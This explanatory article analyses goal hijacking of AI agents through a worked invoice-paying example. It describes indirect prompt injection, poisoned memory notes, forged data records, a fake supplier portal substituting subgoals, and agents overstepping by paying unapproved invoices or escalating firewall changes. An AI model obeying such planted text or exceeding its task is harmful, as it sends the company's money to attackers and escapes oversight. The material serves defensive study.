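# Goal Hijacking of AI Agents: How an Agent's Objective Is Redirected, and How Objective Constraints and Human Confirmation Limit the Harm

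## AI agents, their objectives and the channels that reach them

An AI agent is a language model that plans, calls software tools and reads the results in a loop until it has finished a task. People give agents jobs with many steps, such as repairing a program, booking a trip or paying a month's bills, and let the model choose the steps. An agent's objective is what it is trying to achieve for its user (the person who gives it the task) or its operator (the company or developer that set it up). Goal hijacking is the outcome in which an outside party causes an agent to pursue an objective that neither the user nor the operator set. It is possible because the objective usually exists only as text, and the agent reads a great deal of other text while it works.

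Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents from workflows, which also use language models, by who decides the next step. In a workflow, a programmer has fixed the sequence in code and the model completes each stage. An agent's model chooses the steps itself as it works. For example, a workflow for paying bills would run the same five stages whatever the emails contained, while an agent could add a sixth stage after reading an email.

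### The loop, step by step

Suppose a company uses an AI assistant to pay its suppliers. Once a month, the finance manager asks it to pay that month's approved supplier invoices. The assistant can read the accounts mailbox, where the invoices arrive, and a ledger in which staff record each supplier, its bank details and the invoices they have approved. It keeps a file of notes from one session to the next, and it can send payments from the company's account. Security people would call a payment a consequential action, meaning one that is costly or hard to reverse. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test environment for agents that much later work builds on, includes a similar banking task in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file.

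Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, lays out the mechanics for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the same sequence fits the invoice assistant:

1. A program around the model, often called the harness, assembles a prompt. It contains the operator's instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the manager's request, and for this assistant also the saved notes.
2. The model generates either a message for the user or a request to call a tool. Here it asks for a search of the mailbox.
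3. The harness runs the search and appends the result, say fourteen emails with attachments, to the prompt.
4. The harness sends the whole of it back to the model, which now asks the ledger which of the fourteen invoices staff have approved.
5. The cycle repeats, through the payments themselves, until the model produces a message with no tool call in it, such as a report that it has paid eleven invoices and left three.

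According to Bolin, an agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it reaches that last step. *SoK* (2026), a survey of entry points into such systems, notes that the loop can also end when the agent exhausts its budget or refuses.

*AgentSys* (2026) puts the same process into a formula. At round *k* the agent selects an action *aₖ* according to

π(*aₖ* | *cₖ₋₁*)

where π is the probability the model gives to each possible action and *cₖ₋₁* is the context, meaning everything in front of the model at that moment: the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the tool descriptions, the user's query, and a trace of all earlier reasoning, actions and results. The formula has no separate term for the goal. The query is one ingredient of *c*, and so is every email the mailbox tool has returned. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) makes the feedback explicit with a second equation,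 *mₜ₊₁* = *f*(*mₜ*, *aₜ*, *yₜ₊₁*): the agent's internal state after a step is a function of its old state, the action it took, and the observation *y* that came back. What a tool returns at one step helps to determine the action at the next.

### Where the agent holds its objective

The manager's goal is six words of English near the start of the invoice assistant's context, which soon grows to thousands of words, and no protected slot keeps the goal separate from the rest. In AgentDojo, some tasks give the model up to 7,000 tokens of data and another 4,000 of tool descriptions (a token is a word or a piece of one).

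The model also has to interpret those six words again at each step, whereas a clerk would remember what they meant. Codex sends what Bolin calls stateless requests, which means that each call to the model includes the history again, and the model works out from it what to do next. The history may include some of the model's earlier reasoning, but only as more input. Codex also has a tool for updating its plan, and those updates are added to the history in much the same way.

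So the agent interprets its objective afresh at each step. To carry out the manager's request, it may have to decide whether an invoice dated the 31st of last month counts as this month's, or whether approval still covers an invoice whose amount has changed since staff signed it off. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes models that fill in the details of underspecified instructions while controlling their side effects on the world. By the twelfth step, the agent is following an interpretation of the manager's request that takes account of eleven earlier results. This ability to adjust is most of what makes an agent useful, since a supplier may well have emailed a corrected invoice. It also means that text the agent reads along the way can legitimately have some influence on what it takes its job to be.

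The original wording of the user's request may be lost over a long session. When a conversation approaches the model's context limit, Codex compacts it, replacing the history with a shorter list of items that represents it. In an early version, the model wrote a summary that became the new input, so the user's request could remain only as the model's paraphrase.

Developers try to give an agent's objective priority over other text it reads. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, assigns each message a role and ranks the roles. OpenAI's own rules come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Tool outputs and quoted text come last, under the heading "No Authority", and the model should ignore instructions in them unless a higher-ranked source has delegated authority to them. Similarly, under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*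 (2026), instructions inside an email or a search result count as information that the model may weigh but need not obey.

These rankings are weaker than they look. They describe behaviour that training is meant to instil, and OpenAI concedes in the same document that its production models do not yet fully reflect it. Nothing beneath that training enforces the rankings. David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that a language model makes no internal distinction between data and instructions and only predicts the next token from the text so far.

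The role labels are also coarse, because they record how text arrived, not who wrote it. Emails from the finance director and from a stranger both reach the invoice assistant as output of the mailbox tool. The user role also mixes text from different sources. OpenAI defines it partly as a catch-all for data that developers want to supply, and Codex puts a description of the working directory under it.

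### The channels and who can write to them

A channel is any route by which information reaches the agent. The invoice assistant has six, and would gain a seventh if the company added a second agent, such as one that matches invoices to deliveries.

| Channel | What the invoice assistant reads there | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's instructions | Standing rules, such as paying only suppliers in the ledger | The developers who set the assistant up |
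| User request | Pay this month's approved supplier invoices | The finance manager, and anyone whose text the manager pastes in |
| Retrieved content | Emails, attached invoices, web pages | Anyone who can send an email or publish a page |
| Tool descriptions | What each tool does and what inputs it takes | Whoever builds or hosts the tool |
| Tool results | Ledger entries, payment receipts, error messages | The tool's maker, and whoever supplied the data it returns |
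| Memory | Notes from earlier months | The agent, drawing on whatever it had read at the time |
| Other agents' messages | A list of invoices that match deliveries | The other agent, its operator, and anyone whose text reaches that agent |

Retrieved content normally arrives as a tool result, so technically the two are one channel. The table lists them separately because very different people can write to them. Nearly every row includes text from someone other than the user or operator, and anything such a person could have written is usually called untrusted content. Content can be untrusted without being false or hostile. Nearly all the emails in the accounts mailbox are genuine supplier invoices, but they are still untrusted because the suppliers are neither the user nor the operator.

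An agent has to read a tool's description before it can use the tool, which is easy to overlook when people think of tools only as things the agent uses. In AgentDojo, the prompt includes the documentation of every available tool. Many agents now connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface that Anthropic released. Bolin notes that an MCP server can change the list of tools it offers mid-conversation, so a company that reviewed a tool's description at installation may not have reviewed the one its agent reads today.

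It can be hard to tell where the information in an agent's memory came from. An agent's short-term memory is its context. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) describes long-term memory as usually stored in an external database or in files that persist between sessions. The invoice assistant writes its own notes, but their content can come from other people. If a note from March reads "Supplier prefers payment by the 10th", the manager may have said so, or the assistant may have picked it up from an email. The note doesn't show which unless the developer records where notes come from. The ledger has a milder version of this problem, since staff copy invoice descriptions into it from documents that suppliers wrote.

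An agent that works with other agents needs to know which of them can give it instructions. Under Anthropic's rule for Claude, an agent that directs subagents acts as their user or operator, and it treats whatever they send back as information, never as a command. That rule works when the hierarchy is clear, but *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists as an open question when an agent should trust instructions from a peer as opposed to an orchestrator, the agent that assigns the work. The survey also notes that tool outputs typically go back into the context with no explicit marking of how far to trust them.

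The company cannot simply close the untrusted channels, because the assistant has to read the mailbox to find the invoices it pays.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection means placing text in a model's input so that the model treats it as an instruction. Willison (2022) proposed the term in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* in September 2022, a day after Riley Goodside posted examples involving GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. In these examples, GPT-3 was asked to translate a passage that contained an instruction to ignore the request and write something else, and it followed that instruction. Willison attributed the problem to developers building prompts by joining their own instructions and other people's text into one string.

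Willison took the name "prompt injection" from SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers solved SQL injection by passing the command and the data to the database separately, and Willison at first hoped for an equivalent fix for language models. By April 2023 he had added a note to his post saying that this was extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures. In December 2025, David C called the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because it leads engineers to expect a complete fix when they can probably only reduce the risk.

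In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types to the model. In an indirect one, the attacker's text is in content that the model reads while it works, and the user is the victim. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form and demonstrated it on real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. An attacker would need access to the manager's session to inject the invoice assistant directly, but could do it indirectly with the address of the accounts mailbox, which the company prints on its purchase orders.

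### Measuring attacks and their cost

Researchers judge agents and defences mostly by attack success rate and utility. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's aim, or the share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeds within a stated number of attempts. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks the agent still completes.

AgentDojo, a benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues, has four simulated workplaces, each with a set of user tasks and a set of attacker goals. It pairs every task with every goal in the same workplace. The banking environment has 16 tasks and 9 goals, which make 144 pairs, and the four environments together have 629. For each pair, code checks the final state of the environment (for example, whether money moved, and to whom) to determine whether the attacker's goal was met. The benchmark also measures utility both with no attack present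 and under attack. Under attack, the agent must finish the user's task without harmful side effects.

The second utility figure measures damage that the attack success rate does not. For example, an invoice assistant that sends nothing to the attacker but also fails to pay suppliers has an attack success rate of zero. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect injections, 8.4% of attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 33.8% against GPT-4o-mini. But injections reduced Haiku's task completion rate more, from 75.0% to 52.6%, compared with a drop from 77.5% to 62.6% for GPT-4o-mini.

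Attack success rates from different studies are hard to compare because the denominators differ. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition against 13 models and divided successful attacks by all attempts, which gave rates from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. Overall, 8,648 of 271,588 attempts succeeded, or about 3%. Participants submitted only 67,634 of those attempts for judging, and almost 13% of the submitted attempts succeeded. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, the standard of success was also stricter than AgentDojo's, because the agent had to carry out the harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final reply.

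The number of tries matters at least as much. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* reports an attack success rate of about 1%, counted per attack, for Claude Opus 4.5 working in a web browser against an attacker with 100 attempts per environment. A per-attack rate alone is of little use for judging the risk from someone who can keep trying. If each try had an independent 1% chance, a hundred tries would succeed at least once about 63% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be much higher or lower, but a company that accepts email from anyone should care more about the success rate over many tries than over one.

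A defence can also score well by making the agent useless, or because nobody has attacked it properly. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports a case of both, in which DeepSeek-v4-Pro was tested on AgentDojo's tasks with PIGuard, a filter against prompt injection. A fixed set of attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time without the filter and never with it, but the filter also cut utility without any attack from 89.5% to 54.4%. AutoDojo then generated new attacks to suit the defence, as an adaptive attacker (one who knows the defence and changes the attack in response) would. These succeeded 8.2% of the time overall and 13.2% on the banking tasks, more often than the fixed attacks had without the filter.

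## How redirecting a goal differs from injecting an instruction

Prompt injection is a technique, while goal hijacking is an outcome. An injected instruction may change only a phrase in the agent's reply and leave its objective intact. An attacker can also redirect an agent with text that contains no command. The term "goal hijacking" originally meant a kind of prompt injection, and some papers still used it that way in 2025.

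### How the term changed

Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, divided prompt injections by the attacker's aim into goal hijacking, which tries to make the model print a particular string, and prompt leaking, which tries to make it reveal the developer's hidden prompt. An attacker might hijack a grammar-correcting application, for instance, to make it print "I hate humans". Perez and Ribeiro tried both attacks on 35 application prompts from OpenAI's examples page. Goal hijacking succeeded up to 58.6% of the time against text-davinci-002, the most capable GPT-3 model they tested, and 13.8% of the time against text-ada-001, the least capable. Prompt leaking succeeded at most 23.6% of the time.

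The "goal" in these experiments was whatever one prompt told the model to do with one input. GPT-3 gave a single reply and stopped, so the attacker had no later behaviour to redirect. *AdversariaL attacK sAfety aLIgnment(ALKALI)* (2025) formalises the same idea. A system prompt *S* sets a goal *G*, and goal hijacking occurs when a malicious user input *P* makes the model carry out a different goal *G′*. This definition treats the user as the attacker, so it doesn't fit the invoice assistant, where the user is the finance manager and the attacker is someone else with an email account.

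The meaning shifted when OWASP, an open community best known for its lists of software security risks, turned to agents. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a taxonomy of threats first published that February, includes "Intent Breaking and Goal Manipulation", in which an attacker exploits an agent's planning to redirect its objectives and reasoning. OWASP relates this threat to prompt injection but says it goes further, because an attacker can plant objectives that shift the agent's reasoning over the long term.

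Perez and Ribeiro treated hijacking as one kind of injection, whereas OWASP (2025) treats injection as one of several ways to hijack an agent's goal. OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published in December 2025 with input from more than 100 researchers and practitioners, ranks "Agent Goal Hijack" first. Sotiropoulos (2026), who co-leads the list, writes in *Agentic Security* that it happens when an agent "gets steered toward someone else's objectives". According to LatticeFlow, an AI evaluation company, the entry covers adversaries who manipulate an agent's "objectives, task selection, or decision pathways" through prompt injection, deceptive tool outputs, malicious files, forged messages between agents or poisoned external data.

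"Decision pathways" is a very broad phrase. Almost any false fact an agent reads will alter some decision, so taken literally, the phrase would make nearly every successful deception of an agent a goal hijack. The entry's second name in Sotiropoulos's slides, "Agent Behavior Hijack", is broader still. The narrower sense, in which the objective itself has to change, is more useful because it separates failures that need different remedies.

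*Agent goal hijack*, a lesson from the software security company Snyk, distinguishes traditional prompt injection, which alters a single output, from a hijack, which redirects behaviour over many steps. But one injected sentence can redirect fifty steps and still be an injection. The number of steps affects how much harm follows, but it is weak evidence of which of the two has happened.

### Four cases from the accounts mailbox

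Suppose an attacker can send email in the name of Harlow Paper, one of the company's suppliers. The invoice assistant might then encounter any of the following.

| What the assistant reads | Injection? | Hijacking? | Would a filter that looks for commands catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An email telling AI readers to call Harlow a valued partner | Yes | No | Probably |
| An invoice telling payment systems to fund a "reserve account" first | Yes | Yes | Often |
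| An email stating that Harlow has a new bank account | No | No, on the narrow sense | No |
| A saved note that Harlow's invoices need no approval | Yes, by way of the notes file | Yes | Possibly when the email arrives, probably not afterwards |

The valued-partner email works as an injection, but it only adds a flattering phrase to the assistant's report to the manager. The assistant pays the same invoices it would have paid without the email. This would be goal hijacking under Perez and Ribeiro's definition, since the attacker's string appears in the output, but it is only a nuisance for an agent that pays invoices.

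Wording can still do damage when somebody acts on it. Another of OWASP's ten categories, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation, covers attacks on the person who reads what an agent writes. Sotiropoulos describes an assistant that reports that a supplier payment is safe because it has verified the "policy requirements". A finance operator then approves the payment, which is fraudulent. If the hidden line told the invoice assistant to write "bank details verified" beside a false account, the assistant's objective might be unchanged, but the attacker would be redirecting the manager.

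In the reserve account example, the objective changes. The invoice contains a paragraph, addressed to payment systems, stating that company policy now requires a transfer to a reserve account before any supplier is paid. The assistant makes the transfer and then pays the eleven approved invoices. It has finished the manager's job, but it has also pursued an objective that nobody at the company set, so this is both injection and hijacking. A filter has a fair chance of catching the paragraph because it reads like a command. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), an attacker can get past such filters by using unfamiliar phrasing, splitting the text across several retrieved items, sending it from a source the workflow normally trusts, or hiding it in an ordinary field. On an invoice, that field could be the description of goods.

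The saved note lets the attack take effect months later. In March, an email says that the finance team has agreed to pay Harlow's invoices on receipt, and the assistant writes in its notes, "Harlow: pay on receipt, approval not needed." In June, the manager makes the same six-word request as before, and the assistant pays a Harlow invoice that no one has approved, because it now takes the job to include paying Harlow without approval, which the manager didn't ask for.

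It counts as injection because an outsider supplied the content of a note that the assistant follows as a standing rule. The email did not need to contain a command; a false report of what the company wanted was enough. By June, a filter would be checking a short sentence that the assistant had written in its own file. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* describes the same pattern, in which a document corrupts an agent's memory and affects an unrelated session weeks later, with no detectable anomaly at either point.

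### When only a belief has changed

The email about Harlow's new bank account is the hard case. It states that Harlow has changed banks and gives an account number, but makes no request. If the assistant relies on the email instead of the ledger, it pays an approved invoice from the right supplier, for the right amount, into the attacker's account. Fraudsters used this method on human clerks long before AI agents existed.

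In the narrow sense of hijacking, paying the false account is a case of deception, because the assistant's goal is unchanged. It is still trying to pay Harlow, as the manager wants, but is wrong about who owns the account. When it funds the reserve account, it is wrong about the task itself, and learning that the manager never wanted the transfer would correct it. It is still reasonable to call the false payment a hijack, since the money ends up where it would have if the email had ordered the transfer, and the attacker doesn't care how it got there.

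The difference affects which controls work. A check that compares the payment with the manager's request would pass it, because the invoice is approved, the supplier is known and the amount is correct. Comparing the account number with the ledger would catch the fraud, unless someone has already copied the false number into the ledger.

OWASP's documents put this kind of fraud in more than one category. They list "poisoned external data" among the routes to Agent Goal Hijack, but planted false knowledge also has its own category, Memory and Context Poisoning. OWASP's taxonomy includes a very similar invoice fraud, in which an injection makes a business assistant show the attacker's bank details instead of the vendor's and the user sends the money. The taxonomy lists this case under Human Manipulation because a person makes the payment.

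Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, study a more technical version of the problem and give it a formal definition. They write *I* for the agent's instructions, *D*ₜ for trusted data such as the sender field that an email service fills in, and *D*ᵤ for untrusted data such as the body of an email. The attacker can only add text *A* to the untrusted part. In ordinary instruction injection, the model behaves almost as if the attacker's text were part of its instructions:

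LLM(*I*, (*D*ₜ, *D*ᵤ ‖ *A*)) ≈ LLM(*I* ‖ *A*, (*D*ₜ, *D*ᵤ))

Here ‖ means that the second text sits inside the first, and ≈ means that the outputs are nearly the same. In what Choi and colleagues call agent data injection, the model behaves almost as if the attacker's text were trusted data:

LLM(*I*, (*D*ₜ, *D*ᵤ ‖ *A*)) ≈ LLM(*I*, (*D*ₜ ‖ *A*, *D*ᵤ))

The instructions *I* are untouched in the second formula, so the agent carries on with the user's task, using data the attacker chose.

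The attacker writes an email whose body contains punctuation resembling the marks that separate one record from the next. The email program processes it as one message from a stranger, but the model interprets it as two, the second apparently from somebody the user knows. The imitation doesn't have to be exact, because a model infers structure from what is likely, while a conventional program applies fixed rules. Across six models, the technique succeeded 31.3% to 43.3% of the time on JSON, a common format for structured data, and 33.3% to 100% of the time on web page data.

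State-of-the-art defences held the success rate of instruction injection to between 0.0% and 0.7%, but data injection succeeded up to 50.0% of the time. This is because the defences work by keeping commands out of the agent's instructions, and data injection contains no commands. Choi and colleagues still class it as indirect prompt injection, using the term more broadly than usual.

Data injection is a stronger attack than a plain lie about Harlow's bank account because it can also forge the sender's address. With a plain lie, the sender field would still show an unfamiliar address, which a careful agent might notice.

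### Subgoal substitution

An agent usually breaks its objective into subgoals. The invoice assistant might need to find the month's invoices, look up which ones staff have approved, confirm where each payment should go, make the payments, and report. In subgoal substitution, the attacker replaces some of these subgoals and leaves the overall objective unchanged. OWASP describes this as Gradual Plan Injection, in which an attacker introduces subtle subgoals bit by bit and the agent moves away from its original objective while its reasoning still looks logical.

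It might go like this:

1. An email from "Harlow" warns that the bank details on older records may be out of date and gives a link to a supplier portal. The assistant had planned to confirm the account in the ledger. It now plans to confirm it from the most recent source.
2. The portal, which the attacker built, lists a new account. The assistant saves the number in its notes so that it won't have to look it up again.
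3. The portal also explains that Harlow is closing its old billing system and that customers are settling all open invoices together. The assistant adds a Harlow invoice that is still awaiting approval.
4. The assistant pays both invoices into the new account and reports that Harlow's balance is clear.

A conscientious clerk might look for newer bank details, and might well write them down. Even settling two invoices together could seem tidy. The survey of agent threats calls such attacks emergent, because the harm comes from a combination of authorised actions, none of which need look wrong by itself. A reviewer who checked only whether each step followed sensibly from the previous one could approve all four. Checking the steps against the manager's original request would expose the unapproved invoice, and checking them against the ledger would expose the account.

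The portal tells the assistant something false and also changes how it decides which source to believe, so the attacker's next false statement is more likely to work too. That change, together with the payment of an invoice nobody approved, makes this attack hijacking, unlike the simple bank-details email. OWASP's description calls the result "drift", but "goal drift" usually refers to a change that happens without an attacker.

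### Jailbreaks, misused tools and overeager agents

*Breaking to Build* (2025) describes jailbreaking as a trial-and-error search for prompts that get a model past its safety training. The attacker is normally the user, who wants the forbidden output. In a hijack, the user is usually the victim, and the harmful action may be one that no safety rule forbids. The invoice assistant's whole job is to pay suppliers, so it could refuse every dangerous request and still pay the wrong people.

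Goal hijacking used to mean something much closer to jailbreaking. *Efficient Universal Goal Hijacking with Semantics-guided Prompt Organization* (2024) describes attackers who subvert a prompt so that a chatbot gives replies its developers would normally filter out, such as racist remarks. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes jailbreaking, which disguises a malicious prompt as a harmless one, from injection, which disguises ordinary input as a system instruction.

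Tool misuse is harder to separate from hijacking, since a hijacked agent normally does its damage by using a tool. But an agent can also misuse a tool without any change to its goal. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker manipulates a booking system's function call so that it reserves 500 seats instead of one. Similarly, the invoice assistant might pay $42,000 on an invoice for $4,200. It would still be trying to pay the invoice, so a limit on amounts would help more than a check on its purpose. OWASP's own categories partly overlap, since it lists "Agent Hijacking" under Tool Misuse and also describes it as a common approach to goal manipulation.

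An agent can also exceed its task without outside influence. Asked to pay the month's approved invoices, the assistant might decide that the three unapproved ones are fine and pay those too. The company's bank statement could look much the same as after a hijack, but an investigator searching the mailbox would find no email that caused the extra payments. OWASP's summary of "Misaligned and Deceptive Behaviors" describes agents that develop harmful strategies "without direct malicious input", although a longer description in the same document begins with attackers exploiting prompt injection.

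### Whether the distinction is worth making

Some security researchers doubt that attacks on agents need new names. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which treats agents as operating systems, argues that several of these are classical attacks on mechanisms the agent left unprotected. On this view, indirect prompt injection is control-flow hijacking, in which outside data determines what a program does next. It is also a confused deputy attack, in which one person tricks a program into using the authority another person gave it. Both descriptions fit the reserve-account attack without referring to a goal.

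OWASP's material also supports the sceptics. Its account of goal manipulation starts from the lack of separation between data and instructions, which is also the root of prompt injection. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, introducing the list in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, used EchoLeak as their example of Agent Goal Hijack. EchoLeak was an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that began with hidden prompts. The first control that Velida quotes from OWASP in *Preventing Agent Goal Hijack in AI Agents* is to send all natural-language input through the safeguards OWASP already recommends against prompt injection. If most documented hijacks begin with an injection, it is fair to ask why anyone should track goal hijacking separately.

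One demonstration fits that pattern less well. At an AI Agent Security Summit, presenters submitted an invoice $1,000 over the limit to an agent modelled on FinBot, OWASP's practice target for attackers. The agent correctly refused it, and refused again when they argued. They then exploited the agent's existing goal of processing invoices quickly, and it approved the invoice. The presenters listed prompt injection among the causes but called the label a "bit of a stretch", and they also classified the attack as goal manipulation. The attack worked by making one of the operator's own goals outweigh another, which is hard to describe without mentioning goals. However, this is a single staged example, and a sceptic could still call it injection because the attackers typed text to the agent.

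The better reply to the sceptics is that a control tied to the objective can work without identifying the channel the attack came through. Suppose the company lets the assistant pay only approved invoices, and only into accounts in the ledger. That rule would stop the reserve-account transfer and the payment Harlow's saved note would have caused, even if the text had arrived in a tool description or a message from another agent. A filter has to detect the attack in each of those places, in whatever wording the attacker tries.

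A payment rule can still prevent the saved note from costing the company money, because the note does so only by producing a payment, which the rule can block. The rule would never notice that the note had corrupted the memory layer. This is consistent with a theorem in the survey of agent threats, which states that a control at one layer of an agent cannot detect an attack localised at another.

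Sceptics point out that limiting the assistant's authority would give the same protection as the ledger rule, with no theory of its goals. An assistant with no power to pay unknown accounts can't be tricked into paying one. Limits on authority do less when the attacker is a genuine supplier. Harlow's real account is in the ledger, and the assistant needs permission to pay it. If the manager asks the assistant one month to pay only utility bills, a payment to Harlow is within its authority but outside its task. A fixed permission wouldn't block that payment unless somebody rewrote it for every request, and it would then be a constraint tied to the objective.

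Such a constraint also has to be detailed enough to check the agent's actions against. "Pay this month's approved supplier invoices" doesn't mention bank accounts, so a checker that had only that sentence would allow the payment to the false Harlow account.

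## Why autonomy and planning enlarge the risk

Someone who redirects the invoice assistant gains control of its later steps and its access to the company's bank account, whereas redirecting a chatbot produces one bad reply, which a person then reads. Security researchers give several reasons why autonomy makes hijacking more likely or more harmful, but the evidence for them is uneven. Experiments have varied the length of the task, the amount of reasoning and the point at which the agent encounters the attack. The claims about memory, other agents and absent supervisors rest more on argument and single demonstrations.

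### More content to read

A chatbot that summarises one email reads one piece of untrusted content. The invoice assistant reads fourteen emails and their attachments every month, and it would read far more if the manager asked it to reconcile a year's payments. Suppose it reads *n* hostile items during a task, each of which succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that it resists one item is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it resists them all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. So the chance of at least one success is

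1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.5% and *n* = 200, this is about 63%. With *n* = 20, it is just under 10%.

These numbers are only illustrative. *n* counts only hostile items, and most of what an assistant reads is harmless. If one email in a thousand were hostile, the assistant would have to read about 200,000 emails to encounter 200 attacks. The probability *p* also depends on where the hostile text appears. In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) planted the same instructions in different files. An agent running GPT-5.4 followed them 2.6 times as often in a README or to-do file as in a code or data file.

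The most doubtful assumption is that attempts are independent. An agent may fall for the same trick repeatedly or never, depending on whether it has a particular weakness. The closest available test comes from attackers who try many times against the same scenarios. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports such results for one model, and Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports more. The table compares these results with the formula's predictions from the success rate per attempt.

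| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Formula predicts | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% (13 of 40 scenarios) |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% (1 of 14 scenarios) |

The formula overestimates every time, and by more as the number of attempts increases. In the computer-use test, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in a single scenario. The Opus 5 figures are for the model with reasoning turned on and no added safeguards. They also come from separate runs, but hostile emails within one task share a context, and an agent that has spotted one might be warier of the next. The formula is best treated as a rough upper bound for an agent whose weaknesses are concentrated in a few places. More hostile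 items still mean more risk. Dziemian and colleagues similarly point out that even the low success rates in their competition matter when an agent processes thousands of outside inputs a day.

In coding tasks built by Guo and colleagues, attacks succeeded less often when the task was longer. They varied the length by joining smaller tasks together, and planted one instruction per run. Once the agent had read the instruction, the attack succeeded 23.8% of the time in single tasks, 12.2% in tasks with two or three parts, and 10.7% in tasks with four or five. They don't establish whether this is because the extra legitimate work dilutes the influence of the attacker's text, and the difference may also arise because the groups contained different tasks.

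A longer task can still be riskier overall if it exposes the agent to more attacks, even though each attack is less likely to succeed once the agent reads it. Assuming again that attacks succeed independently, three hostile items at 10.7% each would give about a 29% chance of at least one success, compared with 23.8% for a short task with one item.

Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, ran a smaller study on GPT-4o-mini, an older model. An attack in the first tool result succeeded in 12 of 20 scenarios, one in the second result succeeded in 4, and one in the fourth never succeeded. Success fell mostly because the agent stopped early. When the attack was in the second result, 13 of the 20 runs ended before the agent reached it. Each scenario needed only three tools, so the fourth result lay outside the task. An agent that kept going would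 have read more of these attacks.

Rashidi also varied the number of turns the agent could take, a fairly direct measure of autonomy, but the paper contradicts itself on the result. Its abstract describes success as stable across limits of three, five and seven turns, while a figure shows 10% success at three turns and 65% at five and seven.

### Early errors in a plan

Because each result feeds into the steps after it, an early error can spread through a whole task. With the false supplier portal, for example, the attacker had to mislead the assistant only once.

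*Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how an agent's early mistake can escalate without any attacker. A user asked OpenClaw, an agent that people control through messaging apps, for a basic security check. It went on to change the firewall and restart services until nobody could reach the system. Each tool call looked justifiable given what came before. This was goal drift, not hijacking, but an attacker could deliberately cause the first mistake.

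It is less clear that an attack does more harm when the agent reads it early. Guo and colleagues tested one office task, in which the agent read from four applications, in all 24 possible reading orders over 1,440 runs. The attack succeeded 6.8% of the time when the agent read it first and 4.9% when it read it last, a difference well within the margin of error. However, they counted only whether the agent achieved one fixed attacker goal. An attack that redirected the whole plan would have scored the same as one that added a single step, so the experiment doesn't measure how much of the later work an early attack corrupts.

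Planning can also limit the damage if the attacker's text doesn't reach the planner. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) tested robot systems in which a planner issues subtasks and an actor carries them out. When an injection reached only the actor, the planner kept issuing legitimate subtasks, so the robot could return to its task. Under one attack strategy, the robot always returned, but only after breaking the objects the attacker had targeted. Similarly, an invoice assistant might return to its proper list after one fraudulent transfer, but this would not recover the money.

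### The confused deputy

An agent acts with authority that someone else has given it. If a person approves each payment, the agent gets that authority one payment at a time, but an agent that works alone must be given all of it in advance. It therefore still holds that authority while it reads an email from a stranger.

In 1988, Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, described this problem in a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The compiler belonged to Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, and Hardy calls the story nearly true, with inessential details changed. It went like this:

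1. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so staff gave it permission to write to files there.
2. The company kept its billing records in the same directory.
3. Users could name a file in which the compiler would put debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file.
4. The operating system saw that the compiler had permission to write there, and let it overwrite the billing records.

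The user couldn't have done this directly. Hardy explained that the compiler held authority from two sources, the company and the user, with "no way to keep them apart". It was supposed to use the company's authority for the statistics and the user's for the debugging output, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which it was using.

Staff added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Writing more rules didn't help much either. By Hardy's last count, the rule for opening a file had fourteen logical operators. New permissions created security holes in programs that had been secure, and new restrictions broke legitimate programs. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant access to it. Under that system, the user would have had to give the compiler a capability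 for the billing file, which the user didn't have.

The invoice assistant is in a worse position than the compiler. The compiler's programmers knew which lines of code wrote statistics and which wrote debugging output, so they could in principle attach the right authority to each. The assistant decides on a payment after reading a single text that contains both the manager's request and Harlow's invoice. The bank sees only that the request came from the assistant, which has permission to pay.

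*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk) later gave the first formal definition of a program free of confused deputy attacks and related it to information-flow integrity. Roughly, integrity here means that untrusted input must not influence trusted operations. An invoice assistant could never satisfy a strict version of this requirement, because the amount it pays has to depend on the supplier's invoice.

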